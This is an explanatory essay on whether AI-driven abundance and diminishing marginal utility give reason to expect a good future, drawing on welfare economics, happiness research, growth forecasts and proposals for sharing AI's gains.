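# Abundance after AI and diminishing marginal utility as reasons to expect a good future

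## What does the argument say?

The abundance argument is a case for expecting the long-run future to go well. Its premises are that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that humans stay in control of it. Machines would then do most kinds of work cheaply and in great quantity, and people would become far richer than today. Most people want a fairly limited set of things for themselves, such as health, comfort, company and freedom to live as they like. A society that rich could give almost everyone these things and still have most of its resources left over.

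The argument rests on diminishing marginal utility, the old idea in economics that each further unit of a good adds less to a person's satisfaction than the one before. A second winter coat matters less than the first, and a tenth hardly matters. The elasticity of marginal utility measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. Optimists conclude that satisfying people will come to take only a small share of what a society can produce. They also conclude that people who already have what they want gain little by spending more on themselves, so even a mild concern for others could determine how they use most of what they own.

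Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make the main objection in *No Easy Eutopia*. They accept nearly all of this, but argue that a world could be abundant, free and contented and still achieve only a small part of the value within humanity's reach. Both write for Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go. They disagree with the optimist mostly about what makes a future valuable, and only partly about economics.

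### The premises

Written out, the argument has five steps.

1. AI under human control brings enormous plenty.
2. Most of what people want for themselves is satiable, which means that a limited amount of resources can meet the want almost completely. Plenty therefore meets these wants cheaply.
3. Enough of the plenty reaches almost everyone.
4. The surplus goes to other people's good, and the security that comes with wealth makes societies more tolerant.
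5. A world in which people have what they want is close to the best that humanity could achieve.

Premise 2 does not guarantee premise 3. An economy can produce enough for everyone while many people have no claim on any of it, and workers who can no longer sell their labour could be among them. But if meeting everyone's ordinary wants took a hundredth of total output, a mildly generous government could pay for it.

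Premise 4 contains two mechanisms. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, explains the first, which concerns budgets, as follows. Most people have both selfish and altruistic preferences. As resources grow, the selfish ones are soon satisfied, while the altruistic ones are satisfied slowly or never, since there may always be someone else to help. A poor person spends mainly on her selfish preferences. A person with vast wealth eventually values another dollar spent on herself less than one spent on others, and after that nearly all her extra money goes to others. This doesn't require anyone's character to change, but the second mechanism does. People who grow up secure come to hold postmaterialist values, which put freedom and self-expression ahead of economic and physical safety, and they treat others better as a result.

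How much of this an optimist needs depends on whether she wants to conclude that the future will be good in absolute terms or that it will be near the best humanity could have achieved. The future is good in absolute terms if people's lives go well and nothing terrible elsewhere outweighs them.

| Premise | Does "good" need it? | Does "near the best" need it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plenty under human control | Yes | Yes |
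| 2. Satiable wants | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Wide distribution | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Generosity and tolerance | In a weak form | In a weak form; in a very strong form if premise 5 fails |
| 5. Satisfaction is close to the best | No | Yes, unless premise 4 holds in its very strong form |

The weak form of premise 4 is easy to overlook. Abundance satisfies the wants of those who can buy or vote, and some beings can do neither. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the suffering of farmed animals may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing to date. If they are right, the growth of the last few centuries met many human wants but made the world little or no better overall, and a richer future could repeat the pattern with animals or with digital minds. So even the modest conclusion depends on people caring to some extent about others, or on technology ending the harm as a side effect, as cheap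 meat grown without animals might.

An optimist can defend the ambitious conclusion in two ways. She can defend premise 5, so that a world of satisfied people is already nearly as good as possible and whatever the surplus buys is a bonus. Or she can give up premise 5 and rely on generosity, but then nearly all of the surplus must go to whatever is in fact most valuable, which is a much stronger claim than that rich people will be kind. Forethought accepts that most of a vast surplus would go toward preferences that are never satiated, but points out that these need not be altruistic. A person might want more galaxies for the sake of owning them, and an altruist might be devoted to the wrong cause.

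### Two pictures of a good future

An older essay, Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013), makes nearly the same distinction. Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), noticed that people who expect a good future tend to have one of two stories in mind. He thought the difference mattered and that few people discussed it seriously.

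In the bargaining picture, the people who make decisions want the best for themselves, and their lives matter morally. They strike deals with one another and produce a world that is good to live in, even if none of them is trying to make the world good. An outside observer will approve of the result as long as her values roughly match what these people collectively want.

In the altruist picture, some future people care about others much as altruists do today, and they use whatever influence they have to make the world good. Everyone else may want anything.

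Which of the two pictures someone believes affects what they should work on today. Someone who believes the bargaining picture will want effective governments, efficient markets and a society that keeps running smoothly, while a believer in the altruist picture will care more about what future people value and how much power the altruists among them hold.

The abundance argument relies mainly on the bargaining picture. In premises 1 to 3, self-interested people get what they want, and AI makes their bargains easy because there is so much to share. Premise 5 is that the result is close to ideal. Only premise 4 draws on the altruist picture, and it is secondary in most versions of the argument.

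Christiano himself relies mainly on altruists to make the future good. Self-interest, he argues, may lead people to build a world that is good for them, but it gives them little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to use resources efficiently for later generations. He regards large happy populations as a huge source of value. Self-interest also doesn't ensure that later generations will be capable of happiness. The future might consist largely of automation that experiences nothing, or of minds that crave survival but feel no joy and have no selfish motive to change themselves. He suspects that altruists would account for most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. He says openly that this argument assumes twice as many happy people are twice as good, and a reader who rejects that assumption can reject much of the argument.

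He is still optimistic, for reasons that have little to do with abundance. He thinks selection favours patience over long periods, so the people with most influence in a thousand years will descend from, or carry on the projects of, people who care today about what happens then. In his view, this process removes desires for one's own near-term comfort, and what people want for the distant future is mostly benevolent. He guesses that a future shaped by humanity's combined long-term wishes would be worse than one shaped by his own values by "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000".

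### Measuring how close a future comes to the best

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define "close to the best", since it is not obvious what it could mean for one future to be half as good as another. They give extinction, meaning that humanity dies out and no morally valuable successor replaces it, a value of 0, and the best feasible future a value of 1. Any other future has value *p* if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance *p* of the best future and extinction otherwise, because that gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. For example, a future is half as good as the best if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction.

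The method works only for moral views that can rank any two prospects and do so consistently. The rankings must also satisfy two conditions from expected utility theory. Continuity guarantees that some mixture of the best and the worst futures is exactly as good as any given future in between, so that *p* exists. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two options doesn't change which one ranks higher. Some reasonable views don't meet these conditions, for instance because they treat certain outcomes as incomparable. Many do, including some on which the right act doesn't always have the best results.

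Three terms then get exact meanings:

- A **best feasible future** is one that humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go. It is a very lucky outcome, though still a possible one.
- A **near-best future**, which Moorhouse and MacAskill also call a eutopia, has at least 90% of that value.
- A **mostly-great future** has at least 50%.

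The cut-offs are conveniences. Moving from 10% to 20% of the best gains exactly as much as moving from 45% to 55%.

By this measure, Christiano's guess is less optimistic than it sounds. If a world run entirely on his own values were the best feasible future, a world run on everyone's long-term wishes would, on his guess, be a tenth as good. It would score about 0.1, well short of mostly great. He offered the figure loosely, years before these definitions existed, so it shouldn't be given much weight. Still, someone who is optimistic about human values can easily end up expecting a future far worse than the best feasible one.

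Moorhouse and MacAskill test premise 5 by describing a world they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any one time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and non-biological minds suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill are being generous to the optimist here, since premises 1 to 3 alone would not ensure so little suffering among animals and non-biological minds. If even this world falls far short of the best, premise 5 is doubtful.

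The argument would succeed under what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing liberalism". An easygoing liberal fundamentally cares that people get to live the lives they want, and does not much mind which lives those are. She thinks material abundance and individual freedom are basically enough, and that common-sense utopia is at least mostly great.

Her position has a lot of intuitive force when stated in terms of gambles. If common-sense utopia is mostly great, nobody should swap it for a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. If it is near-best, as premise 5 claims, even a nine-in-ten chance of the best future, with extinction as the alternative, would be no improvement on it. Many people would readily refuse both bets. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own conclusion is hard to accept when put this way, since it implies that a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and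 extinction beats the guarantee of many futures that seem truly wonderful. Attitudes to risk can't be separated from judgments of how good the safe world is, because this definition uses gambles to set the scale of value. A moral view on which we should be very cautious about extinction will therefore place a good safe world near the top.

Easygoing liberalism is an easygoing view, meaning that it counts a wide range of likely futures as close to the best. A fussy view counts only a narrow range. Moorhouse and MacAskill define these terms by considering all the ways the future could go if humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcomes. The rarer mostly-great futures are in that set, the fussier the view, and they give under 1% as an example of very rare. How easygoing a view is depends a good deal on whether it holds that the value of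 a future can grow without limit or has an upper bound.

### Who leans which way

The boldest promises of abundance come from the heads of AI companies, and they concern the early premises. In policy proposals for the United States, OpenAI (2025) foresaw a time when "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) named "universal prosperity" as one of the company's aims, but added that the outcome is not guaranteed and that governments may need new economic models to spread the gains. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) committed to human control and shared gains, and warned that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. According to Fortune (2026), Altman wants to sell intelligence as a utility, like water or electricity, and thinks prices could fall so far that measured GDP drops.

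Elon Musk says flatly that human wants can be satisfied. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* reports that he told an investors' conference, "Super intelligence will saturate all human needs by far," and that a person could wish for a castle and get one as a "side project". He also predicted a "universal extremely high income", but in the reported remarks he did not say how to fund or distribute it. After a White House meeting in September 2026, he called an age of abundance the most likely outcome (Kanchwala, 2026, *Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is more guarded. In a July 2026 essay covered in Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026), he wrote that resources might stop being the main limit on human progress, but that the industry and society were not yet giving themselves the time to get the technology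 right.

These forecasts and aims come from people with products to sell, and OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) states openly that abundance drives the company's business as well as its mission. They describe a future that is good compared with the present, but none compares it with the best future humanity could reach. Altman expects the future, like the present, to be neither all good nor all bad.

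Moorhouse and MacAskill lean towards a fussy view and think an easygoing view is unlikely to be correct. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that he has since raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. This figure is an average over all the futures in which humanity survives, so it is compatible with a small chance of a superb future and a large chance of a mediocre one.

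Moorhouse (2026), in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, thinks some easygoing views are less tenable than they first appear but "not totally doomed". For example, someone might need only their own part of the universe to go as they wish and the rest to avoid anything morally repugnant, and might be confident of getting both. He also worries that expressing futures as fractions of the best makes the low-scoring ones sound barren. A common-sense utopia that scored close to zero would still be far better than the world today, and the joy and freedom in it would be real.

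## How much is an extra dollar worth to someone already rich?

According to premise 2, a limited amount of resources can meet most of what people want for themselves. Economists usually study this with a single curve that relates a person's consumption, *c*, to her utility, *u*, which here means how well off she is:

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η), with u(c) = ln c when η = 1.

The elasticity of marginal utility, η (eta), is about the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. If η is 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. If η is 1, it is worth ten times as much to someone living on $10,000 a year as to someone living on $100,000, and if η is 2, it is worth a hundred times as much.

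Suppose a person starts at c = 1 and becomes a hundred times richer. With η = 2, her utility rises from 0 to 0.99, which is 99% of the way to a ceiling of 1 that she could never pass however rich she became. With η = 1.5, the ceiling is 2 and she reaches 1.8, which is 90% of the way. With η = 1, there is no ceiling, and every tenfold rise in c adds 2.3 units of utility.

So whether abundance nearly satisfies everyone depends on whether η exceeds 1, and by how much. If it does, a *k*-fold rise in consumption covers a share 1 − k^(1−η) of the remaining distance to the ceiling on utility, whatever the starting point.

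| η | Share of the distance covered by a hundredfold rise | Rise needed to cover 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No ceiling | No ceiling |
| 1.1 | 37% | 10 billion-fold |
| 1.26 | 70% | About 7,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 90% | 100-fold |
| 2 | 99% | 10-fold |

Premise 4 is less demanding, because its budget mechanism requires only that the value of an extra dollar spent on oneself keeps falling towards zero, which it does even with η = 1. The curve describes only how much one person gains from her own consumption, so we can't infer from it whether a second flourishing world would add less value than the first.

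### Estimates of η

One way to estimate η is from people's choices about risk. If extra dollars quickly lose their worth to someone, she has more to lose than to gain from a fair bet, so she should pay a good deal for insurance. But estimates from such choices run from 0 to 10 or more, according to *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007). Contestants on game shows behave almost as if η were 0, while one analysis of insurance purchases gave a figure above 10. Standard theory can explain why shares return so much more than safe assets only if η is 30 or higher.

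Layard and colleagues therefore compared how happy people with different incomes say they are, rather than studying their choices. They used six surveys from more than 50 countries, with about 212,000 observations of people aged 30 to 55 between 1972 and 2005. They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10 and controlled for age, sex, education, marital status and employment. They also removed differences between countries and years, since Danes may rate the same life higher than Poles do. Then they estimated the η that best fit the remaining relationship between income and happiness.

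The six surveys gave values between 1.19 and 1.34. The best single value was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37), which was consistent with every survey and every subgroup tested. If 1.26 is right, utility has a ceiling, but a hundredfold rise in income covers only 70% of the distance to it (52% at the lower end of the confidence interval and 82% at the upper end).

Most other estimates are based on how households shift their spending between years when interest rates change. The pooled average of η across 158 British and American studies, most of them of this kind, is 1.61 (95% interval 1.18 to 2.05). At that average, a hundredfold rise covers 94% of the distance, which is much more favorable to premise 2. But the individual estimates vary widely. Among those based on interest rates, about 14% are negative, which would mean that extra dollars become more valuable as people get richer,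 and 26% are above 5. Newer studies average 1.1, compared with 1.9 for older ones, although this gap is not statistically significant after controlling for method and country. A smaller pooled analysis of British evidence gives 1.5.

Governments need a value of η to compare gains to rich and poor people, and gains now with gains to richer people later. The British Treasury relies on the happiness estimate for the first comparison, but has used η = 1 for the second. In the United States, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) published weights that count a dollar as five dollars for a household on about $14,000 a year and as 20 cents for one on about $140,000, which corresponds to an η of about 1.4. The choice between 1 and 1.4 makes little difference when assessing a road or a clean-air rule, but it matters for a society a hundred times richer than today's, because the utility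 of income has an upper limit only if η is above 1.

### Does happiness level off?

Researchers have also asked whether money stops making people happier at some point. This work began in the 1970s, when the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that Americans had grown much richer without becoming clearly more satisfied with their lives, even though richer people within a country report being happier than poorer ones. One possible explanation for this "Easterlin paradox" is that people compare themselves with their neighbours or get used to what they have, in which case a whole society could grow rich and feel no better.

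The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the facts. In large international datasets, they found that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income across individuals, across countries and over time, with no point at which it stops rising. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor replied with data for ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018. They found no significant relationship between economic growth and long-run changes in happiness, and thought the generosity of welfare programmes explained the trends better. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling review this exchange in *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026) and conclude that people in richer countries are reliably more satisfied, but that too few countries have long enough records to settle the long-run question.

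The paradox matters for the abundance argument because AI would make whole societies richer at once. Layard and colleagues compared people with others in the same country and year, and they acknowledge that their evidence can't explain trends over time. Their estimate may therefore reflect the benefit of being richer than one's neighbours, and overstate what people would gain if everyone became richer together.

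Income could also relate differently to moment-to-moment feelings than to life satisfaction, which is a person's judgment of their life as a whole. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to an American survey that asked whether people had felt happy, worried or sad the day before. Average feelings improved with income only up to about $75,000 a year, a figure that became famous.

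Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He sent prompts at random moments to the phones of 33,391 employed American adults and collected 1.7 million reports of how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Reported well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with practically the same slope above $80,000 (0.110) as below it (0.109). He suspected that yes-or-no questions had produced the earlier plateau, because over 70% of the poorest group's answers about positive feelings were already the best possible answer, which left little room to record that richer people felt better. His sample was not representative of the population, although its incomes closely matched the census.

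Kahneman and Killingsworth then re-examined the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers report that both had been partly right. Among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, happiness rises with income up to about $100,000 and then barely changes. The researchers suggest that money does not relieve the miseries left at that point, such as bereavement or clinical depression. For most other people, happiness keeps rising at the same rate, and for the happiest it rises faster above $100,000.

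Even this modest plateau may not be real. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that Killingsworth and colleagues took the threshold from the older study rather than estimating it. When he estimated the curve's shape from the data, the evidence for any flattening was weak, and above $200,000 there were too few people to say much. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* reports a similar check on German, British and Gallup survey data, using algorithms that don't assume a shape in advance, and the results also followed the logarithmic curve.

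The association between income and happiness is small, which the dispute over the plateau has obscured. In the phone data, the correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income is 0.09. The typical person in a household on $250,000 scores about five points higher on a 100-point scale than the typical person in a household on $15,000. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a roughly fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache. These comparisons are between different people, so they don't establish that money caused the difference. But if the causal effect is even roughly this small, abundance would have to do more than raise incomes to make people much happier.

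The evidence on the very rich is thinner. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared 33,269 Americans on a wide range of incomes with two groups of 49 and 2,129 wealthy people, and found the wealthy substantially happier. But a survey of more than 2,000 millionaires from seventeen countries, described on Macmillan Learning's psychology blog, found that above a net worth of $1 million, further wealth hardly predicts happiness. Both results can be true, since millionaires could be happier than everyone else while differing little among themselves. Neither shows how becoming that rich would affect an ordinary person's happiness.

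If happiness keeps rising with income, nobody is close to having everything they want, which is awkward for the optimist. But the continued benefit of money also helps the optimist's case. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* quotes the view that it counts against the worry that people are chasing the wrong things.

### Answer scales and distant incomes

All these surveys use scales with a maximum, so average answers must eventually flatten even if people's lives keep improving. A milder problem is that even well below the maximum, people may report large differences in how they feel as small differences in score. Layard and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers judged how long noises lasted. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings rose more and more slowly as the noises got longer, but when they could use any number, their ratings were roughly proportional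 to the true length.

If happiness answers work the same way, η will look larger than it is. To check, Layard and colleagues used surveys that questioned the same people year after year. Answers near the top of the scale varied less over time than lower ones, which is what squeezing would produce. Correcting for this lowered their estimate of η only from 1.26 to 1.24. The correction assumes that true happiness varies by the same amount at every level, which may be wrong. Layard and colleagues also acknowledge that no correction can recover the shape of the curve without a prior assumption about how income affects utility.

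Extrapolation seems to me the more serious difficulty, if the argument is to carry the weight optimists put on it.

A Washington Center for Equitable Growth author warns that academics know little about the marginal utility of income outside the range from $14,000 to $140,000. *The Happiness of Millionaires*, by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, lists major surveys in which from less than 1% to about 8% of respondents had incomes above $120,000 or $150,000. Layard and colleagues dropped the top and bottom 5% of incomes, where they could see no clear pattern.

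Two curves that are hard to tell apart in survey data at today's incomes can imply very different gains in a world of extreme plenty. Suppose one curve has η = 1, the other has η = 1.26, and they agree at $14,000 and at $140,000. At about $44,000, midway between in proportional terms, they differ by only 7% of the gain from $14,000 to $140,000. In Killingsworth's data, a tenfold rise in income goes with about four points of happiness out of 100, so the gap between the curves would be about 0.3 of a point. At $14 million, the total gain since $14,000 is three times the gain from the first tenfold rise if η = 1. If η = 1.26, it is less than twice that gain, and no fortune could bring it to two and a half times.

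### How much risk is plenty worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the same curve to ask how much risk of human extinction is worth taking for the sake of growth from AI. He finds that the faster marginal utility falls, the less risk is worth taking.

His first model compares the value of growth with the value of staying alive. He estimates from what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. He then supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. With these hypothetical growth and risk figures, society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because at that point the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction equals the gain from 10% more consumption.

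With η = 1, the value of life rises slowly and takes 40 years to reach the point where society should stop using the AI. By then, consumption is 55 times higher and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. With η = 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57%, and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the value of life at which society should stop falls to five times consumption. Life is already worth six times consumption, so society should not use the AI at all.

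Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest chance of immediate extinction worth accepting for each of three prizes.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
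| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With η = 2 and Jones's value of life, an average American already has six-sevenths of the highest utility that consumption could give. Infinite consumption would add only the last seventh, so it could justify at most a one-in-seven risk if the alternative were stagnation. Ordinary growth would provide part of that gain anyway, which halves the maximum risk to 7.1%.

A high η therefore makes premise 2 true, because modest abundance takes people most of the way to the ceiling on utility, but an optimist who relies on it must also accept that getting there quickly justifies little risk. With η at 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1.

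His cautious results, however, depend on an η of 2 or more, which is higher than most of the pooled estimates. Putting Layard and colleagues' 1.26 into his formula gives an acceptable risk of about 31% for infinite consumption, and 1.61 gives about 13%. Some evidence even suggests a value below 1. People with 1% more income pay, on average, only about 0.6% more to reduce their risk of dying, which in standard theory means that η is at most about 0.6. But the theory may be a poor description of how people think about their own deaths.

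Longer lives change the result because they are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units" as extinction risk. A second century of life doesn't lose value the way a second fortune does. The result also depends on how much weight the future gets. As the discount rate approaches zero, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone also falls to zero, because the gamble puts an endless future at stake. But if AI also halves mortality, a low discount rate can push the acceptable risk above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too.

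Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, and he acknowledges that their view would lower the acceptable risks.

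## How much plenty could AI bring, and who would receive it?

Premise 1 is a forecast about production. Factories can build machines far faster than families can raise and train workers, and extra machines are worth little without workers to use them. So an economy can't keep growing just by building more machines. Rich countries have relied instead on inventions, which have raised output per worker by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

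AI and robotics could remove this limit by turning labour into something that factories make. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start with the simplest case, in which machines can do anything that workers can:

Y = AK + BL

In the equation Y = AK + BL, Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and B is what each worker produces. A is what each machine produces, which is also the number of new machines it can build in a year. Even if nobody invents anything, machines build more machines and output grows exponentially. If inventions also raise A, growth speeds up, and the number of machines might double one year and triple the next. Workers' share of income, BL/(AK + BL), falls towards zero.

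Limited land, energy and metals will eventually slow growth, but Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. In their model with a fixed supply of land that earns 5% of income, full automation raises the long-run growth rate more than tenfold, for example from 2% a year to about 27%.

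### What economists expect

Most economists forecast far less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and members of the public. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. Economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population and the modest effects of earlier technologies.

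The survey also described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average. Even if it happened, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the AI professionals expected 5.3%. The disagreement was more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would exist.

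The case for slow growth rests on what economists call weak links. If production needs many tasks and one task can't substitute for another, the scarcest task limits the total. Software makes up about 2% of American output, and in such a model an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly, though people must still decide which matrix to invert.

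Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but their existing machines had kept improving, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If automation continues as it has since 1950, they project that growth will reach only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, they project that growth will explode, but not until around 2060. Their numbers are preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to work out which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

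At the other end are models in which AI speeds up research and the extra output funds more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate such a loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and get a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model approaches infinity. Since no real economy can produce infinite output, the result means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it. Between the extremes, the economist Anton Korinek has a scenario of 18% growth after wages collapse. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares it with a forecast of 30% or more by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The table adds three lower estimates that Karger and colleagues review, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the OECD.

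| Estimate | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Most exposed tasks are of low value or hard to automate reliably | 0.07 points a year added to productivity growth |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | Gradual gains from current kinds of AI | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 |
| OECD, 2025 | Ten years of adoption in highly exposed countries | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year added to labour productivity growth |
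| Economists in Karger and colleagues, 2026 | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% growth in the late 2040s |
| Jones and Tonetti, 2026 | Automation continues as since 1950 | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Korinek, 2024 | Machines substitute perfectly for workers | 18% growth |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Very capable AI within a few years | 30% growth or more by 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti, 2026 | The whole economy automates like computing | Explosion around 2060 |
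| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Full automation of software research, 5% elsewhere | Explosion within six years |

Forecasters who accept the same mechanism still disagree about timing. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of 30% or more in 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case that Jones and Tonetti consider, because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner.

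The abundance argument is about the long run, so whether machines can eventually do the last essential tasks matters more than exactly when. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines that can do all work can be built at any price, rising wages will one day make them worth building.

### Millions of times richer

In the budget mechanism behind premise 4, Forethought assumes that society's main decision-makers will be "millions or even billions of times richer" than people are now. The table shows roughly how many years of steady growth it would take to reach that wealth if the population stayed the same.

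| Growth per year | 100 times richer | A million times | A billion times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 190 | 560 | 840 |
| 5.3% | 90 | 270 | 400 |
| 18% | 28 | 83 | 125 |
| 30% | 18 | 53 | 79 |

Even slow growth eventually makes people a hundred times richer, but a millionfold gain within a lifetime requires something close to full automation and probably leaving the Earth. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, the researcher estimates that capturing 5 to 10% of incoming sunlight would supply about a million watts per person. That is only a few hundred times what people use now, so the rest of a millionfold gain would have to come from using energy better or from space. Shulman estimates that the solar energy available in the rest of the solar system is about 2 billion times the Earth's.

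"Richer" is also hard to define at this scale. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, each person's share of a million watts could run 50,000 expert minds. Shulman values the work of those 50,000 minds at more than $50 billion a year at today's high professional wages. But nobody with 50,000 expert assistants would pay $100 an hour for one more, so the gain in living standards would be much smaller than this figure implies.

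Forethought's assumption is about decision-makers, who may be few. If a thousand people owned everything, each would have about eight million times today's average wealth, even without economic growth. So the assumption could hold even if premise 3 fails.

### Why sharing could be cheap

If world output rose a thousandfold while the population stayed the same, dividing just 1% of it equally would give each person ten times today's average output per person, or roughly $140,000 a year. If most of what people want for themselves is satiable, this would largely meet premise 3.

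Shulman thinks that ordinary politics could achieve this. Governments already redistribute a noticeable part of what their countries produce, and some spend half of it. He says that if output rose a hundredfold or a thousandfold and governments kept redistributing at existing rates, people would on average be hundreds of times richer. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that if 1% of world output is enough for everyone to live in luxury, whoever holds power needs only a little goodwill to provide it.

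The owners would lose very little by giving up 1% of what they own. An owner whose wants can be satisfied would hardly notice, because an extra dollar is worth so little to someone that rich. Even an owner who wants as many galaxies as possible would lose only one in a hundred.

Competition is a bigger worry. If growth comes from reinvesting output, an owner who gives away 1% might grow by 29.7% a year while a rival who gives nothing grows by 30%. If they started out equal, the generous owner would still be half the rival's size after 300 years, so giving costs little for generations. Over thousands of years, though, the rival would own nearly everything unless a rule made both of them share.

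Several proposals are meant to secure the sharing of AI's gains in advance. The best known is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI put forward in 2020. AI companies would sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, such as those above 1% of world output. Signing costs a company little now, because no company knows whether it will ever earn that much, but a court might struggle to enforce the promise later against a company that powerful.

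The profits from AI may also go to people other than its developers. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, note that the developers of a new technology usually earn less from it than the owners of whatever it makes more useful. Railways, for example, enriched the people who traded goods by rail far more than the people who ran the trains. A promise to share profits could therefore miss most of the windfall if only AI developers sign it.

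Public funds and dividends would draw on more sources of wealth. Korinek and the AI company Anthropic have each published policy frameworks that include sovereign wealth funds, in which a state invests on behalf of its citizens. Shulman suggests auctioning the right to use natural resources and paying the revenue to everyone, since a charge on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. He imagines a citizen who could earn $500,000 a year by working but receive $100 million from such a scheme, and expects voters in a democracy to choose the scheme.

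Trammell and Patel object that resource taxes can't contain inequality, because natural resources earn no more than about 5% of income. But if the economy grew a thousandfold, 5% of it, divided equally, would give each person fifty times today's average output. A resource tax could therefore satisfy premise 3, which requires only that everyone become rich, even if the richest kept getting further ahead.

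Political support is uncertain. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 37% of economists favoured a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. More of them, 72%, favoured retraining workers for an economy with AI, but retraining is of little use if machines can do every job.

### When wages no longer carry income to people

Most people today receive their share of a country's output as wages. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation could raise or lower wages. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, plentiful machines make human work more valuable. But if investing in robots pays more than investing in equipment for human workers, owners will shift their money to robots, and wages can fall.

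Some jobs may survive because customers want a human to do them. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. Shulman doubts that even childcare jobs would survive, because a robot nanny could be available day and night, draw on experience with millions of children and cost almost nothing. Parents who wanted a human nanny round the clock would have to pay for a whole team.

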